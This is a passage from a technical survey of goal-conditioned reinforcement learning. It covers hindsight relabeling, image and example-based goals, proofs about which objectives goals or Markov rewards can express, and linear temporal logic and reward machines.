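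The researchers trained agents on small problems and tested them on 1,500 mostly much larger ones. In the tower-building problems, for example, training used up to 14 blocks and testing used 20 to 50. Agents trained with full-state relabeling solved 51.0% of the test problems, compared with 82.4% for subset relabeling and 78.6% for lifted relabeling. LAMA, an established planning program that searches for a solution to each problem, solved 80.8%. The learned agents chose one action after another without backtracking, though the researchers picked the best of ten training runs for each type of problem.

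With subset and lifted relabeling, the goals grew harder as the agent improved, because relabeling assigns each attempt the largest partial goal the agent achieved. Full-state goals stayed about the same size throughout training.

Subset relabeling fails if the goal has only one atom. In a maze where the goal is to be at a particular location, the agent either gets there or achieves no part of the goal. Ten runs totaling 120 hours produced no successful attempt. Lifted relabeling replaced the goal location with wherever the agent ended up, and the agent learned to solve every test maze.

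Partial goals have a subtler weakness. Dropping atoms from a goal enlarges the set of states that satisfy it, and an agent can reach this larger set in a way that makes the original goal unreachable. In one domain, the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it runs out of gluten-free ingredients, it can never feed all the children, but relabeling still counts the attempt as a success because it fed some of them. Ståhlberg and Geffner report that the training data therefore didn't teach the agent to avoid such dead ends.

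### Photographs as goals

A goal can be an image when an object's state is hard to list as coordinates or facts, as with a rope, which can bend anywhere along its length. Lin and colleagues used camera images as goals partly because sensors for such objects are hard to build. A user can photograph the desired shape without describing it.

Deciding how close the current image is to the goal image is difficult, and comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a pale cup covers 1% of the picture, 0.5 brighter than the background. If the cup is in the wrong place, 2% of the pixels differ by 0.5, and the mean squared difference is 0.005. It stays at 0.005 whether the cup is 10 cm or a metre away, as long as the two outlines don't overlap. If the cup is in the right place but a cloud dims the whole picture by 0.1, the difference is 0.01, twice as large.

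Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, replaced pixels with a learned code. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers z and the other reconstructs the image from that list. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) gives the resulting reward as

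r = −‖z − z_g‖,

where z_g is the code of the goal image. During training, the agent practised on goals that it drew at random from the space of codes, so nobody had to supply photographs until the agent was ready for use.

A code that is good for reconstructing images isn't necessarily good for measuring progress toward a goal image. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, found that similarity between codes depends heavily on the robot's own body. The robot can move its body directly, so it learned to match its pose in the goal image and ignored the objects. They trained a network to predict how many steps it takes to get from one image to another. Moving the arm takes few steps and moving a kettle takes many, so this distance depends more on the objects. Given one goal image, their agent could move a kettle, a light switch and a cabinet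 in a simulated kitchen. Similarity between codes still worked better when the task was to copy a body pose.

A photograph also leaves things out. A cup on a shelf looks the same in a single image whether it is at rest or about to slide off, and the image doesn't show a crack in the back of the cup or a plate that broke outside the frame. An image goal can therefore require the lighting to match even when it doesn't matter, while placing no constraint on anything the camera can't see. More cameras and short clips reduce these omissions, but each extra view adds details that have to match.

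### Systems that plan towards an image

Several recent systems learn to predict the consequences of actions and search for actions that lead to the goal image, instead of training a goal-conditioned policy. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran et al., 2025) encodes the current image and the goal image with a network trained on video. A second network predicts how the encoding will change under a sequence of actions. The planner samples many sequences, keeps those whose predicted final encoding is closest to the goal's, and samples again around them. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts over. Only the distance at the end of the sequence counts, as in Nasiriany and colleagues' variant of the distance reward.

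*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that the encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, while the action model needed only 62 hours of robot video. Planning took about 16 seconds per action, according to the survey, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates full video images. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the system moved a robot's hand to within 4 cm of the position in a goal image. To pick up an object and put it somewhere else, it needed three goal images on a fixed schedule, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result.

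Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a larger successor on 23 robot datasets and gave it only an image of the final result as its goal. On a real arm, their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, grasped the object in 67% of attempts, lifted it in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. On the same three tasks, π₀.₅, a model that follows written instructions, scored 5%, 0% and 53%. They caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the two models were trained differently and given different kinds of goals. They suspect that π₀.₅ did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, a problem that image goals avoid.

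The researchers made the goal images by running the robot through a preset motion and placing the object by hand, so someone had to produce the desired outcome before the robot could work towards it. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but it makes photographs less useful as goals when nobody has achieved the result yet.

In two of their simulated tasks, success depended heavily on the prediction model. In one, an obstacle stood between the hand and its target, and models with fewer than 300 million parameters tended to leave the hand stuck on the wrong side. In the other, the robot had to push an object and return to its starting pose, so the start and goal images differed only in the object's position. Models succeeded at pushing only once training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, whereas simple hand movements worked from about 10²⁰. Mendonca and colleagues saw a similar problem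 with kettles and robot bodies, but overcoming it took far more computation here.

Other recent work changes the codes. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions by object, reports that point-by-point comparison of codes gives weak guidance when the robot is far from its goal. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tie the codes to the physical configuration and motion behind the images. Their model predicts future codes without reconstructing the images. Their planner succeeded in 98% of attempts on PushT, a standard pushing task, and 87% on a cube task from OGBench.

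### Changing the code and changing the goal set

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether a better description of the goal always leads to better behaviour. They used OGBench mazes, where a computer can work out the shortest route between any two cells. They described each goal by its exact distance from up to 256 landmarks, which is the ideal version of a code that other researchers had trained networks to approximate. They gave these exact codes to two standard learning algorithms and changed nothing else.

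The exact codes were no better overall than the learned codes. Six of nine comparisons showed no clear difference, the exact codes did better in two, and the learned codes did better in one. Adding noise to the exact codes made little difference, even when it reversed the order of the distant goals. The researchers also tried giving each cell a list of random numbers with no information about distance. In a large ant maze, one of the algorithms succeeded in 31.9% of attempts with random codes, 30.0% with exact codes and 32.2% with learned codes.

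Adding the same random codes to the agent's current state helped far more, more than doubling its success rate to about 70%. Raw coordinates change very little from one cell to the next, whereas the random codes made neighbouring cells easy to tell apart. A simpler method, adding sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to its input, worked even better. It raised success from 32% to 84% when the agent also had the learned goal codes, and to 71% without them. The learned goal codes therefore did help once the input made the agent's position clear.

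Sakib and colleagues changed how the network receives a goal, but every code, even a random one, still identified the same cell, whereas Vélez García and colleagues changed which states count as success. The code could matter little even if the goal set matters a lot. The maze result also doesn't settle the question for images, where the agent has to work out the goal from the pixels. Sakib and colleagues tested no image goals, and they found that the benefits did not carry over to manipulation tasks.

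### Showing examples of success

A user may recognise success but be unable to write a predicate for it, and a single photograph would specify too many details. The user can instead supply a few dozen images of cups on the shelf, in different positions and lighting, and let a classifier learn what they have in common.

In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, variational inverse control with events (VICE). It trains a classifier to tell the user's examples from states the agent visits, and uses the classifier's output as the basis for the reward. With equal numbers of examples and visited states, the best possible classifier outputs

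D(s) = p_E(s) / [p_E(s) + p_π(s)],

where p_E(s) is how common the state is among the examples and p_π(s) is how often the agent visits it. Suppose for simplicity that all successful states look alike, and that they make up all the examples but only 1% of the agent's early visits. The output for success is then about 0.99, while a cup on the floor gets 0. If the agent later succeeds all the time, the output for success falls to 0.5, because the agent's own successes now appear among the negative examples. Success still scores higher than failure, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour.

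VICE keeps retraining the classifier because a fixed one may wrongly accept states that neither the user nor the agent had produced. If the agent finds such a state and keeps returning to it, the state becomes a common negative example and its score drops. Correcting these errors matters because, in tests by Lin and colleagues, mistakenly rewarding failures did much more harm than failing to reward successes.

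Benjamin Eysenbach, Sergey Levine and Ruslan Salakhutdinov removed the separate reward in 2021 with recursive classification of examples. Their classifier estimates whether an action will lead to success in the future. If P(s, a) is the discounted chance of success, then

P(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Pr(success now) + γ · E[P(s′, a′)],

where the average covers the next state and action. This is a Bellman equation for the occupancy reward, scaled by 1 − γ. The algorithm trains the classifier on examples of success and on its own predictions for the next step, so it learns a value function without a reward function.

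Examples always leave some doubt about which set the user meant. If every photograph shows a blue cup, the examples fit "a cup on the shelf" and "a blue cup on the shelf" equally well, and which goal the classifier learns depends on how the network generalises. With a binary query, the user can specify whether the cup must be blue, but only if colour is one of the numbers in the state.

### Targets that no policy can reach

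Suppose a typing error puts the target for the cup 20 cm behind the surface of a wall. The cup can't get there, so every policy gets the same score under the arrival reward, and also under the penalty for each step if nothing ends the attempt early. A policy that smashes the cup then scores the same as one that leaves it alone.

The distance reward does rank them. At γ = 0.99, a cup that stays a metre from the target scores −100, while a cup held against the wall from the start scores −20. The best policy is to press the cup against the wall forever. That might be a sensible approximation if the user wanted the cup near the wall, but not if the correct target was across the room.

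A trained network always produces some action, even if every action scores equally under the objective. Which action it produces depends on how it generalises from other goals. Relabeling helps little, because every relabeled goal is one the agent reached. The only evidence that a goal is impossible comes from failed attempts at commanded goals, and only if some of those goals were impossible too. Mendonca and colleagues deal with a related case by assigning the maximum distance to images from other attempts. That can teach the agent that an image is out of reach, but if every state is at the maximum distance from the goal, the agent still has no direction to move in.

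Small mismatches are less of a problem. Lin and colleagues used an exact-match test, which made every goal image effectively unreachable, but their robot still learned to push a rope into shape because the network produces similar outputs for similar images.

Full-state goals are especially easy to make impossible by accident. If a user edits a recorded state to move the cup from the upper shelf to the lower one, the joint angles still put the hand at the upper shelf, with the gripper closed around a cup that is no longer there, and no arm can reach that state. A query that ignores the arm makes the goal reachable again.

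## What a target state can express and what needs a reward function

A goal set doesn't have to specify the arm's pose, the colour of the cup or anything else that doesn't matter. But some objectives don't match any set of target states. Showing this requires a test for whether a goal or a reward function captures an objective.

### When a specification expresses an objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives. It defines an environment as the states, actions, transition probabilities and starting distribution, without any reward. An objective is a ranking of all the policies in that environment, with ties allowed. A goal or a reward function expresses the objective if it produces the same ranking. This test is stricter than requiring only the same optimal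 policies.

They prefer the strict test because training often stops short of an optimal policy, and the ranking of imperfect policies then decides what the agent learns. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, illustrate the difference with a textbook grid containing a goal cell and a fire cell, both of which end the attempt. If the task is to reach the goal as quickly as possible, an agent that walks straight into the fire scores the same as one that never leaves the start, though most designers would rank the first agent lower.

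Both tests depend on the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressed by some reward function in each of several environments even when no single reward function works in all of them.

### What "reach g" leaves out

Let a goal be any set of states, and score each policy by the arrival reward, E[γᵀ]. Suppose a cup stands on a shelf, and at each step the arm either leaves it alone or pushes it off. A fallen cup breaks and stays on the floor. The objective is to keep the cup from ever falling.

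With two states, there are four possible goal sets. The set {floor} makes pushing the best policy. All policies tie under the other three, because the two sets that include the shelf count as reached at step 0 and the empty set can never be reached. The arrival reward therefore fails even the weaker test, while a reward function with a penalty of 1 for the step onto the floor passes it.

The occupancy reward also passes the weaker test here, since it rewards every step the cup spends on the shelf. But it measures how much of the time a condition holds, not whether it holds throughout. Suppose the arm carries a cup of water that must stay upright. Policy A tips the cup for one step in every attempt. Policy B never tips it in 90% of attempts, but in the other 10% it knocks the cup over for good at the step when A would have tipped it. B is better at keeping the cup upright throughout, yet at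 γ = 0.99 it loses on average ten times as much occupancy reward as A, because a permanent failure loses as much reward as 100 single steps and happens in a tenth of attempts.

A reward function can subtract a penalty each time the cup tips over, so B scores higher. It would also penalize a second spill, although the first one already broke the condition. The designer can prevent that by ending the attempt at the first spill.

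Wear is harder to capture with a goal because the states may not record it. Suppose two policies move the arm through the same states, but one uses gentle motor commands and the other uses violent ones that wear down the gears. Every success predicate is a test on states, so both policies get the same score for any goal set, whether the score is based on arrival, occupancy or distance. A reward function R(s, a, s′) can penalize the violent actions. Adding a wear counter to the state would allow the goal "cup on the shelf with wear below 5", but this goal treats a wear of 1 and a wear of 4 as equally good.

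Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, say that goal-reaching can't express some common tasks, such as manipulation with costs on the quality of motion and navigation where some routes are preferable to others. They still use goal-conditioned policies to help learn such tasks. Their method compares the actions a trained policy takes for two different goals, and learns a representation in which two states are close together if reaching them requires similar actions. A second policy then takes this representation as input and learns the new task from an ordinary reward function.

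Goals also can't weigh one outcome against another. Suppose an apple is worth 2, a pear is worth 1, and the agent has three options that all take equally long:

| | 50% chance of an apple | 60% chance of a pear | 10% chance of an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected worth | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Success with goal set {apple, pear} | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Success with goal set {apple} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
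| Success with goal set {pear} | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

With the goal set {apple, pear}, an agent ranks the 60% chance of a pear first, because both fruits count equally as success. With {apple}, it ranks the 50% chance of an apple first, which satisfies the weaker test, but it also ranks a 10% chance of an apple above a 60% chance of a pear. It would therefore make the wrong choice if the 50% chance of an apple were unavailable. Goal sets that count getting no fruit as a success don't produce the right order either.

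The same difficulty arises when outcomes are certain. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces one sequence of events, which either passes or fails a yes-or-no test. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no such test can put three of these policies in strict order, so it can't express a preference for an apple over a pear and a pear over nothing. A discount factor adds ranks, but they depend only on how soon the agent succeeds.

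### A goal that no discounted reward can match

Every goal-reaching reward is a Markov reward function once the goal is fixed, and many reward functions correspond to no goal. However, the goal of reaching g eventually, with no preference about when, is not a special case of a reward function.

Suppose the agent starts next to g. At each step, it moves to g with probability α and otherwise stays where it is, and once at g it never leaves. The chance that it still hasn't moved after n steps is (1 − α)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero for any positive α. All policies with α above 0 therefore reach g with probability 1 and tie for best, and only the policy that never moves ranks below them. The discounted arrival reward produces a different ordering, shown here for γ = 0.99:

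| Chance of moving at each step (α) | Probability of ever reaching g | Discounted arrival reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.497 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0098 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other reward functions don't solve the problem. Let r₀ be the reward for staying, r₁ the reward for moving to g, and r₂ the reward for each later step at g. The expected return satisfies

V(α) = (1 − α)[r₀ + γV(α)] + α[r₁ + γr₂/(1 − γ)],

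which gives

V(α) = [(1 − α)r₀ + α(r₁ + γr₂/(1 − γ))] / [1 − γ(1 − α)].

The denominator is at least 1 − γ, so V(α) is continuous in α, including at α = 0. If a discounted Markov reward gives the same value to every policy that moves (α > 0), it must therefore give that value to the policy that never moves (α = 0) as well.

The argument holds only if γ is below 1. Without a discount, the arrival reward measures the probability of ever reaching g, so it produces exactly the ordering for "reach g eventually".

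Subramani and colleagues prove a similar result for the opposite objective, never entering the second state, also in a two-state environment. The policy that always stays in the first state is best, and all others tie below it. Their proof splits the return into an early and a late part. If α is small enough, the agent almost certainly stays throughout the early part, and discounting makes the late part negligible, so the return approaches that of always staying. The proof covers stochastic policies and every discount factor below 1. They also show that a reward function can express this ordering if policies are scored by their long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum. Under the same scoring, a reward of 1 for each step at g can express the objective of reaching g.

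The mismatch is mostly harmless when the agent has to reach something, because the discounted reward favours moving at once, which is also one of the best policies for the original goal. It is more serious when the agent has to avoid something. Suppose the arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing the cup off the shelf at every step. If it runs forever, it is certain to break the cup. But with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 for the fall, its expected penalty is 0.0098, compared with 0.99 for pushing the cup off at once. A perfectly safe policy has an expected penalty of 0, and errors in the value estimates could easily hide such a small difference.

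### Turning a reward function into a goal

Within a fixed environment, then, goals and discounted rewards can each express orderings that the other can't. If the designer may add states to the environment, any discounted reward problem can become a goal-reaching problem. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Add two permanent states, success and failure, and change each step as follows:

1. The agent takes action a in state s, and the environment draws the next state s′ as before.
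2. With probability γ, the attempt continues from s′.
3. Otherwise the attempt ends, in success with probability R(s, a, s′) and in failure the rest of the time.

The goal is to reach the success state, without any further discount. Whatever the agent does, the attempt is still running at step t with probability γᵗ. It ends on that step with probability 1 − γ, and if it does, the chance of success is the reward rₜ. Adding up all the steps gives

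Pr(success) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ(1 − γ)rₜ ] = (1 − γ)J(π),

where J(π) is the expected discounted return in the original problem. The factor 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so the two problems rank all policies identically.

Rewards outside this range must first be shifted and scaled. If rewards range from −1 to 1, for example, each reward r becomes (r + 1)/2. Adding a constant to every reward changes all returns equally only if all attempts last equally long. An attempt that used to end early must therefore continue in a final state, whose reward of 0 also becomes 1/2. Otherwise, the shift would encourage or discourage ending early, as the step cost did for the robot that could fall over.

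In this construction, an apple always leads to success and a pear leads to success half the time. The three options then succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the intended order.

The success state can also express wear if the reward depends on the action. Suppose the arm earns 0.5 for a gentle step, 0.4 for a violent step, and 1 for every step after the cup reaches the shelf. If it needs ten steps either way and γ = 0.99, the gentle policy reaches the success state with probability 0.952 and the violent one with probability 0.943.

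Somebody still has to write the reward function, which now determines transition probabilities. Looking at the shelf is not enough to check for success, because success depends partly on a random draw. The construction is fairly easy to implement, since a training program can draw the random numbers and record the outcome without changing the robot or its surroundings.

However, learning is likely to suffer, because the agent gets one yes-or-no result at the end of each attempt instead of a numerical reward at every step. If a designer builds such an environment for each of several reward functions, the environments also have different transition probabilities, so they no longer share the dynamics that hindsight relabeling relies on.

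### Rankings that no Markov reward produces

Markov rewards cannot express some objectives, even when infinite time is not the obstacle. Abel and colleagues consider deterministic policies in a finite environment and define three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

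Their main example has two states with two actions in each. Imagine a robot that lays out a cup and then a saucer, over and over, and can choose red or blue for each. The state records only whether a cup or a saucer comes next. The robot has four deterministic policies, one for each combination of colours. The reward for placing a cup can't depend on the colour of the saucer, so the value of each policy is a cup part plus a saucer part. It follows that

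V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red).

Suppose every combination is acceptable except blue with blue. If the three acceptable policies must tie for best, the equation implies that the fourth ties with them, so no reward function works. If they only have to score higher than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each red piece works, because only the all-blue policy earns nothing. Abel and colleagues treat the version with ties as standard, but they prove their theorem with a task that no reward function can express under either version.

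In the crockery example, the task is to make the colours match. If both matching policies had higher value than both mixed ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Changing the transition probabilities or discount factor wouldn't help. From any policy that isn't optimal, the agent can reach an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving with each change. If a reward function ranked both matching policies above the others, there would have to be a path between them through acceptable policies only. But switching from all red to all blue takes two changes, and the policy in between is mixed. The same problem arises when the task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

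Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists. A fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality. Standard methods can efficiently solve a list of such inequalities or show that they have no solution.

This efficiency depends on allowing rewards to take any value. If rewards must come from a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The proof uses rewards of 0 or 1 that depend only on the next state, which are occupancy rewards for a goal set. Finding a goal set that ranks policies as intended can therefore be much harder than finding a reward function that does.

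Researchers estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

A reward function can express the crockery task if the state includes the cup's colour when the robot chooses the saucer, because the robot can then earn 1 for a matching saucer. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that resolves the original example with a simple procedure for adding states. As with the success state, this works only if the designer may change the environment.

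### Five axioms for a reward function

Bowling and colleagues list five axioms that preferences must satisfy before a Markov reward can represent them. The axioms compare probability distributions over histories, because outcomes can depend on chance. The first four come from the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** Given any two distributions, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
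- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If it prefers an apple to a pear, it also prefers a coin flip for an apple or a plum to a coin flip for a pear or a plum.
- **Continuity.** If it prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to nothing, some chance of an apple is exactly as good as a certain pear.

With the values used above, the chance in the last axiom is 50%, the same number that the success state assigned to the pear.

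These four axioms guarantee that every history can be assigned a utility u such that the agent prefers whichever distribution over histories has the higher expected utility. A reward function then exists if rewards may depend on the whole history so far, because the reward at each step can equal the change in utility. Computing that reward could require remembering the whole history.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, makes the memory unnecessary. Take two histories A and B and put the same step t in front of both. The advantage of A over B must then change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on the step:

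u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two lotteries, without using utilities. If γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between A and B, the agent doesn't care whether the extra step would delay A or B.

They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. The discount can be any value from 0 to 1 and can differ from step to step. For example, a discount of 0 after the first spill has the same effect as ending the attempt there.

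Setting the discount to 1 is not enough to recover the ties in "reach g eventually", because Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their expected totals after n steps, for all sufficiently large n. After n steps, a policy that moves with probability 0.5 is always slightly more likely to have reached g than one that moves with probability 0.01, so the two don't tie.

The matching task breaks the fifth axiom. A red saucer is better than a blue one after a red cup and worse after a blue cup. Since γ(t) can't be negative, an earlier step can reduce or remove the red saucer's advantage, but can't reverse it.

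### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can read these results as support, because much of the apparent trouble comes from information missing from the state. Bowling and colleagues let the designer compute rewards from observations that the agent doesn't have, so a designer who can see the cup's colour can reward a match.

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies lead to the same events, so it is hard to say what purpose would favour one of them. People often violate the axioms when they make choices, but this does not count against the reward hypothesis, since Bowling and colleagues distinguish how people behave from the goals they can state. Even Abel and colleagues concede in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the hypothesis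 hardly deserves to be called a dogma and that it led to many of the field's best-known results.

The critics reply that some reasonable purposes break the axioms. *Three Dogmas* begins with completeness. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice can't be ranked against each other without a context. Completeness allows indifference, but being indifferent is different from being unable to compare. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a pound more, while someone who can't compare them may still be undecided after a small raise. A reward function has to rank every pair of outcomes, even if its designer has no ranking for them.

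The paper also challenges independence, which rules out some common attitudes to risk. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of one million removed from each, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

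A defender can call the Allais choices a mistake, but it is harder to say that of choices made under a budget. Suppose a taxi company wants its trips to be as fast as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. A fast trip uses 15 units and a slow one uses 8, so the company chooses slow trips. Then half of all customers start cancelling, and each cancelled trip uses 4 units. Fast trips now average 9.5 units, within the budget, so the company switches to them. The switch violates independence, because nothing has changed for the customers who still travel. Bowling and colleagues construct a more abstract example of this kind and conclude that such constraints can fall outside what they mean by a goal. Critics can fairly object that engineers routinely write constraints like this.

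Adding information to the state doesn't always help either. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its score is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of the number it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward function can make this policy optimal if the state records the first number, but it still can't rank all randomised policies correctly, because variance isn't an average of scores for individual attempts.

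The independence axiom applies to goals as well as reward functions, because a probability of success is also an average, with a score of 1 for each successful attempt and 0 for each failure. Suppose the user wants the arm to succeed in at least 95% of attempts and has no preference between success rates above that. Subramani and colleagues prove that scoring each trajectory and averaging the scores can fail to express a threshold of this kind. If successful attempts score higher than failures, a success rate of 99% always beats 95%, and if they score the same, 95% is no better than 50%. Neither a goal nor a reward function can express this objective, even if it can depend on the full history of the attempt.

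## Goals that refer to sequences, conditions and programs

Some objectives concern a whole trajectory, such as keeping a cup upright throughout an attempt or matching a saucer to its cup. A designer can express them by adding the relevant history to the state. With temporal logic, the designer writes the objective as a formula, and a program computes what the agent has to remember.

### Formulas about trajectories

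Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about sequences of events. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and Michael Littman and colleagues studied it as a way to specify reinforcement learning tasks in 2017. Formulas start from conditions on a single step, such as "the cup is on the shelf". They combine these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and with four operators that refer to time:

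| Formula | True at a given step if |
|---|---|
| ○p (next) | p holds at the following step |
| ◇p (eventually) | p holds at that step or a later one |
| □p (always) | p holds at that step and every later one |
| p U q (until) | q holds at that step or a later one, and p holds at every step before then |

"Put the cup on the shelf and never spill" becomes

◇shelf ∧ □¬spill.

The formula is either true or false of a trajectory, and a policy's score is the probability of making it true, so nobody has to choose a penalty for spills. Under □upright, the policy that briefly tips the cup of water in every attempt scores 0, and the one that knocks it over for good in 10% of attempts scores 0.9. The occupancy reward ranked the first policy higher.

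The formula ¬spill U shelf, which uses the operator U ("until"), forbids spills only until the cup reaches the shelf. This may be closer to what someone means by "don't spill it on the way".

This way of scoring ignores how long a policy lasts before it fails. An arm that runs forever with a 1 in 10,000 chance of knocking the cup down at each step scores 0. So does an arm that knocks the cup down at once, although most users would much prefer the first.

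### Turning a formula into a target state

An automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a few states and moves between them as events occur. Three states are enough to track the cup formula:

| Current state | Neither event | Cup on shelf, no spill | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Shelved | Failed |
| Shelved | Shelved | Shelved | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

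The training program runs the automaton alongside the environment and gives the agent the pair (s, u), where s is the environment's state and u is the automaton's. If a colleague refills a spilled cup and puts it back on the shelf, s may look as it did before the spill, but u is still "failed".

For an attempt of fixed length, the formula now reduces to the target of finishing with u = shelved, so the methods for target states apply again. These include hindsight relabeling, because the program can run a different formula's automaton over a recorded attempt to check whether the attempt satisfied that formula.

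If the attempt never ends, the agent has to reach "shelved" and stay there, since a later spill would undo the success. With ¬spill U shelf, a later spill doesn't matter, so the agent can't leave "shelved" once it gets there, and the goal is an ordinary target state even without a time limit. Other formulas require more than reaching a state once. For example, □◇charger requires a robot to keep returning to its charger, and its automaton has a marked state that a successful run must visit infinitely often.

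The automaton can also get large. To check whether a robot has visited ten rooms in any order, it needs a separate state for each possible set of rooms visited so far, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

### Rewards on the transitions

A reward machine, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the same device with rewards attached to the automaton's transitions. In the version that Subramani and colleagues analyse, each transition selects a Markov reward function, which sets the reward for the environment's current step, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards. A machine with a single state is equivalent to a Markov reward function. A machine whose states record the cup's colour can express the crockery task.

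The designer still has to choose the rewards, and discounting can make a worse policy score higher. Suppose the machine for the cup gives a reward of 1 for moving from "waiting" to "shelved" and −1 for moving from "shelved" to "failed". A hasty policy shelves the cup at step 10 and spills it at step 110. At γ = 0.99, its return is 0.904 − 0.331 = 0.573. A careful policy that shelves the cup at step 60 and never spills it has a return of only 0.547. A penalty of 2 would put these two policies in the right order, but the hasty policy would come out ahead again if it spilled the cup at step 310, because discounting shrinks any fixed penalty to almost nothing if the spill comes late enough.

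### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Subramani and colleagues included LTL and reward machines in their comparison of 17 formalisms. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can, so a single ordering it cannot match in one environment is enough to rule this out. They determined whether this relation holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

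Five of the formalisms can each express an ordering that none of the other four can:

| Formalism | Score of a policy | Objective it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | Never spill, however late |
| Reward machines | Discounted sum of rewards that depend on a machine's state | Match each saucer to its cup |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Keep a machine running as much of the time as possible |
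| Regularised reinforcement learning | Discounted return minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Do well while staying unpredictable |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | A function of the expected return | Do well enough, with no credit for doing better |

The proofs show why these differences arise. Neither a Markov reward nor a reward machine can reproduce the sudden drop in score that "never spill" gives a policy as soon as it has any chance of a spill. An LTL formula sorts trajectories into only two classes, so it can't grade them. Limit average reward isn't affected by anything that happens only at the start, such as breaking ten cups before serving perfectly forever. The last formalism in the table applies its function after averaging over attempts, so it can express a threshold, which no scoring of individual trajectories can.

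Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything the practical ones can. In the extreme case, the designer ranks all policies directly. This covers every objective by definition, but nobody could write out the ranking for a real robot. Another formalism uses an arbitrary function to combine several expected returns. For full expressive power, it needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 40,000 for an environment with 100 states and four actions.

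Another proof shows that expressive power can have little to do with usefulness. It applies an arbitrary function to the return of each trajectory, with rewards chosen so that no two trajectories have the same return. For instance, with up to nine possible transitions, we could number them 0 to 8, use those numbers as rewards and set γ = 0.1. The decimal digits of the return then give the trajectory's transitions in order, and the function can assign the trajectory any score. This can express every way of scoring trajectories, but two almost equal returns may have completely different scores, so an agent could learn little from one about the other.

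Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 formalisms is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They prove their claims about expressive power but only suspect the one about optimisation, since they did not study how hard each formalism is to optimise. They also consider only policies that act on the environment's current state, whereas an agent with an LTL goal would normally see the automaton's state too. Many, but not all, of their results also hold for policies with memory.

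### Combining goals and combining behaviours

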